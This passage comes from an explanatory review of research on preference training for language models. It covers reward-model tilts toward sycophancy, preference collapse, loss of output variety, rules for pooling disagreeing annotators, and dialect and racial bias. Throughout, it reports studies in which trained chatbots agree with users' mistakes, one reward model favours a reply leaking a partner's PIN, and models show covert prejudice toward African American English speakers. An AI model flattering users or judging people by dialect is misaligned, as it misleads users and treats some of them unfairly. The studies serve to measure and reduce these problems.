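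The guarantee doesn't apply to the college example. The fitted scores there are off by about 13 points on both votes involving the Pell Grant response. If essay advice and campus visits are equally common, the bias against the grant would have to exceed 2.0 for the guarantee to apply, but the 80/20 vote gives only 1.39. The fitted scores still tilt against the grant, by 1.65. The tilt can also go in the opposite direction to the bias. In one of the paper's examples, people's preferences form a cycle, and the fitted tilt is 0.07 against agreement although the mixed-pair bias is 0.32 in favour.

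Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement. Annotators may find an agreeing response kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistake and pick the response that confirms it. If the second reason is common, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as in PRISM and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. This remains a conjecture because nobody has yet compared otherwise similar models trained on feedback from prompt writers and from other annotators.

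### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tilts, using factual questions from the SycophancyEval benchmark. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's stance and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

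The reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts and favoured correction on the rest. The proportion favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot's reply. These percentages alone don't show whether training on all the prompts together would make a model more sycophantic, because that also depends on the size of the tilt on each prompt and on how often the base policy agrees.

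The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to another model's ordinary responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on the others, as they had predicted. Any other result would have been surprising, because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to pick the winning responses. Still, the result is evidence that a tilt measured on responses written to instructions carries over to responses that another model writes without such instructions.

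They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version it started from. Both were public models, and the reward used in the PPO training may not have resembled any of the three that the researchers measured. The comparison therefore shows that sycophancy increased, but not that the biases in those three rewards caused the increase.

The experiment's instructions are a weakness. One told the model never to correct the user or admit that the user could be wrong, which probably also made the responses warmer and more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to this style, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one listed template, the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the chatbot's favourite colour. If such prompts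 count towards the 30–40%, the figure doesn't strictly measure how often reward models favour a mistake.

The tilts could come from human preferences, because Shapira and colleagues report using only reward models trained on human comparisons, not AI feedback. But they didn't examine those comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test whether annotators' choices tilted the reward. Part of the tilt might instead come from pretraining, which left lasting differences between reward models in the experiments by Christian and colleagues described earlier. Examining the mixed pairs in the original datasets would help separate these two sources.

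The theorems also assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any response any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. None of this holds in practice, and Shapira and colleagues accept that the resulting errors could change the predicted effects. For instance, training may lead to odd responses that the reward model overrates because its training data contained nothing like them. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement to cancel the amplification, but the researchers have not trained a model with it.

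### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, which introduced the term "preference collapse", begins with a 51 to 49 vote between two responses. The winning response scores only 0.04 higher. If training maximised the average reward with no penalty on drift, the model would still give the winning response every time, because any use of the other would lower the average. With the penalty, the same lead produces the gradual rise calculated above for the flattering answer.

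The base policy can also outweigh annotators' preferences, even when the reward model represents them perfectly. If the base policy produces one response 99 times as often as another, and annotators prefer the rarer one by 60 to 40, training at β = 1 lowers the common response's probability only from 99% to 98.5%. The paper proves that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove this dependence on the base policy. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not change the biased target the model is trained toward.

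The researchers sampled pairs of responses from OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B to see how lopsided base policies are. In many pairs, the base policy gave one response nearly all the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suggest that differences in length may be responsible. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of one half, a response of 30 tokens is about 1,000 times as likely as one of 40.

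A model can express the same opinion in many different ways, each with a tiny probability. One exact wording can therefore be 1,000 times as likely as another even if the model expresses the two opinions equally often, so comparing the probabilities of two particular texts does not show that a minority view has disappeared.

### Matching the annotators' split

As a remedy, the same paper proposes preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. Training maximises

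average reward + entropy of the trained policy,

where entropy is the average of −ln(probability) over the model's responses. By the same reasoning that gave the closed form, the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The odds between any two responses are then the exponential of their score gap, which under the Bradley–Terry model are the odds of the vote. A 51/49 vote gives a 51/49 mixture whatever the base policy did before. The paper proves that no other penalty based on a response's probability achieves this, apart from variants that add terms with no effect on the optimum.

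The method failed when the researchers applied it directly. Without the base policy, which had kept the output readable, OPT-1.3B produced gibberish. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens that are plausible candidates at each step, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. This happened because meaningless strings far outnumber sensible responses. If there are a trillion meaningless strings for every sensible response, the sensible ones must score 27.6 higher to make up even half of the output.

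A second version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the base policy, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. The mismatch between each trained model's preferences and the reward model's, measured on pairs of responses with 0 as a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. More than half of the mismatch remained in both models. The average Llama response also grew from 108 tokens to 254.

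The measure compares the trained model with the reward model, not with people. If pooling has already biased the scores or pushed a minority's favourite to the bottom, a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce that. The paper recommends matching only for prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion or taste.

### Later work on lost variety

Slocum and colleagues start from the observation that the KL penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model's output varied, and it keeps the output close to what the base policy would write. They give each job its own weight, a for variety and c for closeness, so that the best policy becomes

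trained probability of y ∝ (base probability of y)^(c/a) × exp(r(y)/a).

In standard RLHF, the weights a and c both equal 1/β. With a 60/40 vote and a base policy that praises 80% of the time, standard training with both weights at 0.1 produces 99.6% praise. Raising a to 1 while leaving c at 0.1 would reduce this to 63%.

When used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the Helpful and Harmless data, the method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than the usual approach of making a DPO model choose its words more randomly. But quality dropped as the settings approached full proportionality, and intermediate settings gave the best results, possibly because some of the disagreement in the data is error, and giving extra weight to the majority removes some of that error, much as a vote would. In a separate test on mathematics problems, standard DPO did best on easy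 and medium questions, while the more varied models did better on hard ones when they had many attempts.

Changing β does not help good responses that the base policy rarely writes. If two responses have equal scores and the base policy favours one by 80 to 20, the ratio stays at 80 to 20 for every β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that common settings tend to make a narrow set of responses the target of training, so a better algorithm would only reach that target more precisely. Its remedy is to raise the rewards of good responses that the base policy seldom produces until they are as likely as the common ones. In the paper's experiments, this increased variety without lowering quality. But the developer still has to decide which responses count as good, and that decision can carry the same bias as the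 original scores.

Annotators may add to the base policy's influence. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Collecting more data would not remove this preference, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include it. Even a weak preference could matter. If the base policy uses a familiar phrasing 80% of the time, and annotators pick it over an equally good one 53% of the time, training at β = 10 would raise the familiar phrasing's share to about 93%. The same paper reports that fine-tuning does not always cause collapse. Depending on the model and the dataset, fine-tuned models can instead be more varied than the data they are meant to match.

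Models also lose variety at stages other than preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. One version learned to reason from the written-out solutions of two other models, and the other learned from a wider range of examples.

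| Stage | Reasoning version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. In both versions, imitation, which came before the models had learned from any comparisons, removed more variety than DPO did. DPO removed little in the reasoning version, but imitation had left little for it to remove, so the small loss doesn't show that DPO is harmless. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions.

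The study measures overall variety, not the share of answers that favour a majority's view. A GPT model judged some of the comparisons used for DPO in the general version, so the 23% loss can't be attributed to human annotators alone. Still, a developer who finds a narrow range of opinions in a finished chatbot would need to test the model before and after preference training to know whether the feedback caused it.

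## What changes when the same ratings are combined in a different way?

If averaging causes a bias, combining the same judgments by another rule should change it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 annotators in the US and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three annotators per response.

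All the prompts concerned gender, and many were provocative. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The results may not apply to ordinary conversations.

Annotators disagreed about 85% of the responses, but any difference on a five-point scale counted as disagreement, even when one annotator agreed that a response was toxic and another strongly agreed. The 85% figure therefore isn't comparable with the 39% of MultiPref pairs on which annotators chose different winners.

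### Which annotators rated differently

The researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The table lists every statistically significant difference. The last column gives the chance that a person in the first group would agree that a response has the quality, if an otherwise similar person in the comparison group had a 50% chance of agreeing.

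| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black and White annotators | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black and White annotators | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
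| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first row as men rating responses 18% less toxic, but 0.82 is an odds ratio, so the difference is smaller than that wording suggests. They tested 70 differences, and three or four would reach significance by chance. Whether raters lived in Germany or the US made no significant difference to their ratings of any of the five qualities.

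Raters within the same group differed considerably in their toxicity ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44 in each group. A model trained only on women's ratings would still average over women who disagree with one another.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used DPO, treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one, and took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

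Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often when trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points more often when trained on White annotators' ratings than on Black annotators'. Changing who gave the feedback changed the models even when the number of ratings was equal.

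Oddly, in the last two results, conservative and Black annotators were more willing to call a response emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. In all three contrasts, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored higher. Perhaps annotators who approve of most responses leave fewer clearly worse responses for the model to learn from. GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may also be closer to the judgments of liberal and White annotators. Two experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with them 85% of the time. But nobody asked members of each group which model they preferred, so the experiment can't establish that a model trained on a group's own ratings serves that group better.

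### Five treatments of disagreement

For the main comparison, the researchers trained models on the same toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement. They did not report how many training pairs each method produced, so the last column gives the most ratings each could have supplied, based on the dataset's size.

| Treatment | Change in toxicity (0–1 scale) | Ratings available at most |
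|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Keep one rating at random | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only responses with full consensus | −0.039 | about 260 |

In the paper's main result, preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping all ratings also meant training on about three times as many. If every model made the same number of passes over its data, the model with the most data also received the most training. Data size is an even more obvious explanation for the weak result from full consensus, which discarded about 85% of the responses.

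The number of ratings can't fully explain the results, because three treatments left one rating per response and still differed. Rounded averages did much better than majority votes, probably because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, which leaves no majority. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 4, breaking the tie at random is the same as keeping one rating at random, which would explain why majority votes and randomly kept ratings had such similar results. The average is 2.3, which rounds to 2 and draws on all three opinions.

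Averaging would also have reduced an error that the study's design introduced. Each annotator rated five responses drawn at random, so different people usually rated the winner and the loser. A response could therefore lose just because its annotator was strict.

The result is evidence against majority voting in small panels, but not against averaging. The rounded average achieved 95% of the reduction achieved by keeping every rating. Keeping every rating is also a form of averaging, since DPO pools the conflicting pairs. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, which is plausible, but both successful treatments merged that signal into one set of preferences.

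A larger drop in toxicity also doesn't mean that a treatment is fairer. Most annotators presumably want less toxic answers, so the drop mainly reflects how well training picked up that shared preference. A treatment could reduce toxicity the most and still ignore a minority's view of what is toxic.

Pooling ratings for different criteria did clearer harm. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but adding emotional awareness ratings to the dataset shrank the reduction to 0.159. Emotional awareness gained almost nothing from pooling, rising by 0.084 compared with 0.083 from training on its ratings alone. The criterion used to rate each pair was hidden context, as in the experiment that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness.

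### Consensus with equal amounts of data

In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) separated the effect of consensus from that of data size, though their judges were reward models instead of people. GPT-4o wrote two good answers to each of 10,000 open-ended prompts, and two reward models each chose one. The reward models agreed on about 6,000 pairs. A small Gemma model trained on those pairs averaged 55.9% on two chatbot benchmarks, compared with about 52% for models trained on the same number of pairs labelled by either reward model alone.

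Requiring more judges to agree made the results worse. Adding a third judge shrank the data to 4,000 pairs, and the score on one benchmark fell from 52.2% to 50.8%. Adding a fourth left 3,000 pairs, and the score fell to 46.7%. Stricter agreement probably made the labels cleaner, but the loss of data outweighed the benefit. The same trade-off could explain why full consensus did poorly in the toxicity experiment.

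The pairs on which the judges disagreed added little. When Yin and Shi restored them with random labels, the average benchmark score fell to 54.6%. It was 56.4% with one judge's real labels on all 10,000 pairs and 54.7% with the other's. However, other language models scored the benchmarks, and they may give higher scores for the same qualities that the two judges agreed on. A preference that only one judge had could change the fine-tuned model's answers without raising its score.

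*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbot characters to be engaging, includes a similar test with human annotators. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of their judgments. They tested how often each reward model picked the winner on pairs where all three annotators agreed. The two columns show results for reward models that score one response at a time and those that read both together.

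| Training data | Scores one response | Reads both responses |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these judgments | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| Every judgment, including conflicts | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One judgment per pair, chosen at random | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training on one random judgment per pair worked as well as training on all three, so the conflicting votes neither did much harm nor added much information. This would happen if the disagreements were mostly random and the reward model could average them out across many pairs. But accuracy on unanimous pairs can't show whether dissenters lost out, because nobody dissented on those pairs. When tested against a single random judgment per pair, with contested pairs included, all the trained models were right only 59–62% of the time. The experiment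 also tested only reward models, not language models fine-tuned with them.

### How much error a vote removes

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) gives a sense of how far annotators' errors cancel when their choices are combined. Single annotators agreed with the researchers about which summary was better 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three annotators agreed 77% of the time.

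If each annotator had independently matched the researchers with probability 0.72 on every pair, a majority vote of three would have matched them 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28, or 81%, of the time. The actual improvement was a little over half of that 9-point gain. Several annotators therefore probably made some of the same errors, either because they had similar biases or because certain pairs were hard for everyone. The researchers' choices were not a perfect standard, and some of the remaining disagreement may be a difference in taste.

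Removing judgments that annotators had made with low confidence generally made the reward model less accurate, even though the remaining labels were cleaner. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

A gentler option is to keep every annotator but give some less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their choices accordingly. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, this raised a Llama model's win rate on a chatbot benchmark from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Most annotators received high reliability estimates, while a smaller group counted for less. The data contain no independent record of who was right, so a careful annotator with unusual tastes could look unreliable. A benchmark that rewards broadly popular answers would not show that this person's preferences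 had been lost.

### Groups that want opposite things

These experiments mostly involve people whose preferences differ only in degree. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated sharper conflict with 60 artificial annotators in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed ones, and the third technical, formal ones. The annotators followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time and made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts.

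The researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons. They also sorted the annotators into three clusters by which responses they chose, and fitted a separate model to each cluster's comparisons.

| Group | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Labelled "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Labelled "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All annotators | 46.9% | 67.9% |

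The groups in the simulation were the same size, so it contains no majority, though Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets the majority dominate. The pooled model's 46.9% is no better than guessing, as one would expect with evenly matched groups. If one group wants the short answer, another wants the long one and the third has no preference, any single ranking will be right about half the time.

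The results would differ if one group were a minority. If 80% of annotators prefer short answers, 20% prefer long ones, and everyone follows their own preference 85% of the time, short answers win 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of comparisons. A pooled model that always favours short answers would match 85% of the majority's choices but only 15% of the minority's. Testing this effect requires varying the group sizes, as experiments on MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains for the worst-served group, have done.

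The fall in the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, from 15.9 points to 9.6, is also weak evidence. The researchers held back a quarter of the annotators for testing, which leaves roughly 80 comparisons per group. With samples that small, the gap would average about nine points even if all three groups were served equally well, and a gap of 16 would appear about one time in ten. The overall rise of 21 points is too large to be chance. However, the separate models had an advantage over the pooled one because they relied on information about which cluster each annotator belonged to. The simulation did not train a chatbot, which would need the same information about its users.

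### Changing the weight of each group

A developer who knows the groups can score each response separately for every group, then choose how to combine the scores. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared four ways of combining them. They treated each country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys as a group and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict how people would answer multiple-choice questions. A separate predictor for each country scored the model's output. The final reward was either the average, lowest or highest of these scores, or an adaptive combination that gave more weight to countries the model had served badly so far.

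The choice of rule usually made little difference. In one set of runs, all four rules gave an average distance of 0.05 between the model's predictions and the countries' opinions, and a distance of 0.06 for the worst-served country. Differences were larger when the model had to rank the answers. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule protects the worst-served group best, but some of the scores they cite for that group match the averages over all groups in their results table. In one such case, the table lists the worst-served country at 0.47 under plain averaging and 0.45 under the adaptive rule, where higher is better.

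They acknowledge that the survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy every group, since any reasonable combination will suit all countries if their answers are similar. *APPA* (2026) tests adaptive weights on three model families and reports larger benefits. In the best of several configurations, the worst-served group improved by 28% over averaging. Taking the lowest score helped the worst-served group but reduced overall performance.

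### Averaging as a cause of bias

The evidence that averaging helps comes from human ratings, while the clearest evidence here that it harms comes from simulated annotators. Both can be true, because averaging removes error when people broadly want the same thing, as most probably do with toxicity, but fails some of them when they want opposite things. It is unclear how often people giving real feedback want opposite things, because none of these experiments trained chatbots on the same human comparisons both pooled and separated by group, then asked each group to judge the results.

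A different rule would also not remove a prejudice that most annotators share. Majority voting exaggerates it, as in the earlier example of the insult that few annotators noticed. Keeping only the unanimous votes exaggerates it further, even though it would make the labels look cleaner. If 90% of annotators prefer a response that contains a subtle stereotype, that response wins 99.9% of the unanimous votes in panels of three, because a panel almost never consists of three dissenters.

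## Does preference training remove prejudice against social groups or hide it?

Annotators can correct a prejudice only if they notice it. Most would reject a response that called Black people lazy, which is overt bias because it names the group. Far fewer would notice if a model suggested lower-status jobs to people who write in African American English. This bias is covert because the dialect only implies the group. Preference training could therefore reduce overt bias and leave covert bias unchanged, or even strengthen it if annotators share the prejudice.

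### Dialect in reward models

African American English is spoken mainly by Black people in the US and Canada and has its own grammar and pronunciation. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested how 17 open reward models score it. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and responses in African American English, applying rules for grammar (such as dropping "is") and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. The content stayed the same, so a reward model unaffected by dialect should have picked the same response in both versions.

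All 17 models picked the better response less often in African American English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the African American English version it scored a reply that supplied a PIN higher. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in preference datasets and suggest that this explains part of the drop.

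The researchers also compared the scores of the two versions of each response, because lower accuracy alone doesn't mean that the scores are biased against the dialect. Every model scored the mainstream version higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The mainstream version also scored higher when the prompt was in African American English. Training on such a reward would push a chatbot towards mainstream English, and strong optimisation would enlarge even a slight preference. Some users may want a chatbot to use mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

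The tilt towards mainstream English was not consistent on text written by people. The researchers had 2,365 passages of African American English, mostly tweets, with mainstream versions that people had written. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Tweets without prompts are unlike the text that reward models normally score, which may explain the mixed result. But the tilt on software-generated text may also have come from flaws in that text. In an earlier test, speakers of the dialect rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model that marks down odd spelling would score such text lower whether or not it penalised the dialect itself. The accuracy results rely on the same software, so they have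 the same weakness. Testing mainstream English distorted to a similar degree would help separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the distortion.

### Words for social groups

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the whole-vocabulary scoring method described earlier in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten open reward models to score every entry in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A small model built on Gemma ranked "blacks" near the bottom of its roughly 256,000 entries, alongside slurs and words about murder and rape. One built on Llama ranked "homosexuals" near the bottom, among fragments of computer code.

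The researchers then compared the reward models with visitors to the website EloEverything, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. "Black people" ranked around 203rd out of about 7,500 topics for the visitors but 6,591st on average for the reward models. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, but neither fact easily explains a gap of more than 6,000 places.

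A low score does not necessarily mean that a reward model has learned to treat the group as bad. "Human sexual activity" dropped almost as far, from 45th to 5,913th. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses, so reward models learn to penalise any mention of them. Their search for the short answers that the Gemma-based model scored lowest supports this, because "Jews" appeared in answers to both "greatest thing ever" and "worst thing ever". A model that had simply learned to associate Jews with bad things should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question.

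Penalising any mention of a group can still do harm, because a chatbot trained on that reward might avoid mentioning the group even in ordinary conversation. The explanation fits the audit of the Helpful and Harmless data described earlier, in which words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part. But the researchers inferred the cause from the scores. They did not remove the suspect comparisons and retrain the reward models, nor did they train a chatbot on the rewards.

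### Whose opinions score highly

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 US groups on 493 Pew Research Center survey questions. For each question, Yang used each model to score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages and measured how close these were to each group's answers. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views were among the furthest away.

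This ranking may partly reflect how divided each group is. Suppose a reward model gives "yes" and "no" equal scores, which convert to 50% each. One group splits 55 to 45 on the question and another splits 80 to 20. On Yang's measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the model gets 0.95 for the first group and 0.70 for the second. Groups with strong shared opinions would then look poorly represented by every model that scores the answers almost equally. That could also explain why the ranking was so similar across models.

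Yang's tests of stereotypes gave less consistent results. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model favours a stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or irrelevant sentence, two reward models leaned towards stereotypes and several others showed no clear preference. One of those two, UltraRM, was among the most accurate on BBQ, a test with questions such as which of two men planted a bomb, so a good result on one stereotype test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Telling the reward models which group to answer for barely changed which opinions they favoured. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

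### Judging people by their dialect

A chatbot can show prejudice when it judges the writer of a text, even if it shows none when asked about the writer's group directly. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet about bad dreams included "they be feelin too real", which was translated as "they feel too real". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". A second test used tweets that weren't translations of each other, since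 people who speak differently may also write about different things.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models and compared the results with studies of Americans' stereotypes dating back to 1933. The adjectives that the models associated with African American English were more negative than any those studies had recorded about African Americans. When the prompt named African Americans instead, the adjectives were much more positive. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, the top five adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group, but a different five, all negative, came up when only the dialect implied it.

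Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When given only a defendant's statement, they convicted in 68.7% of cases if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. The researchers also tested whether the models reacted badly to any dialect or to any departure from standard English, and they report that neither explanation accounted for the results. Their evidence of prejudice against this dialect is therefore stronger than the reward model scores on machine-written text.

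Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback had changed. Both models are long out of date, but the claim that preference training hides prejudice comes from this comparison. Favourability in the table runs from −2 to 2, and a higher strength means a stronger association between the stereotypes and African Americans or their dialect.

| Measure | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback | Significant change? |
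|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability, group named | −0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Strength, group named | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |
| Strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |

Overt stereotypes improved a great deal. Covert ones showed no significant change, though this does not prove that they stayed the same. The degrees of freedom imply only 18 measurements for each comparison, nine per model. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the strength of covert stereotypes therefore runs from about −0.02 to 0.09, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about a sixth to a rise of about 60%.

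Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback teaches models to mask racist attitudes. The gap between overt and covert favourability more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, but the whole increase came from improved overt stereotypes. A model could learn to answer questions about African Americans politely without learning anything about dialect. The word "masking" suggests that one underlying attitude produces both kinds of answer, and we can't establish that from the scores alone.

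### When "black" and "white" could be colours

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined a model's internals for a reason why explicit and implicit bias might diverge. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had fine-tuned to be helpful and safe, usually called the aligned model. To measure explicit bias, they asked how far the model agreed with statements such as that black is related to a revolver and white to a wallet. To measure implicit bias, they asked it to assign "black" and "white" to the same words. An unbiased model should almost never agree with the explicit statements, and should link "black" with the negative word half the time on the implicit task.

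Alignment cut the share of biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit task, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

The result reversed when the prompts made race clear. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time, so it linked the negative words more often with the white names. When the prompts instead described the words as colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model treats an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so the safety behaviour it learned for race doesn't take effect.

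They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B with a method called activation patching. A language model represents each word as a set of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a new prompt, which asked whether a blank word referred to race or colour. They then subtracted the change in the probability of "race" from that of "colour". In the aligned model, the result was 0.188, nearly the same as when the original prompt specified colour (0.189). When the original prompt used names, it was −0.345, indicating race. In the base model it was −0.022, so neither meaning dominated.

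The researchers then made the aligned model treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. Replacing the ambiguous activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that used the words to mean race lowered it to 42.4%, and explicit bias also fell. These experiments are good evidence that recognising race affects the answers. But one of the published fine-tuning examples describes unequal enforcement of workplace policies, so the fine-tuning may have taught the model about discrimination as well as the meaning of the two words.

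The same evidence makes it less certain that racial bias rose. English speakers use "black" negatively in phrases unrelated to people, such as "black mood". If the aligned model treats the word as a colour, much of the 91.4% may reflect that usage. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a reasonable standard for judging how an answer might affect readers, but meeting it doesn't show that the model became more prejudiced against Black people.

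Part of the rise could also come from better instruction-following. Base models often fail to do what a prompt asks, and this one's 49.6% agreement with the explicit statements is about what random answers would give. If it had the same word associations as the aligned model but answered at random 66% of the time, its implicit score would be 0.66 × 50% + 0.34 × 91.4%, or 64.1%, which is what the researchers measured. In that case, alignment would have made an existing association more visible without strengthening it.

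The proposed mechanism also has a gap, because the researchers tested it by examining the internals of Llama 3 8B, where the safety behaviour that recognising race is supposed to trigger was much weaker than in the 70B model. After alignment, the 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model.

### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Two studies from 2026 compare prompts that name a group or dialect with prompts where the writing only implies it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) used tweets with the same meaning in African American and standard English. Covert bias was worse when a model judged the two versions together, and worse still when the dialects were labelled. Overt dialect bias also remained after safety fine-tuning. These results contradict the simple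 rule that preference training fixes overt bias and leaves only covert bias. The side-by-side format matters because AI judges that supply preference data often compare two responses this way.

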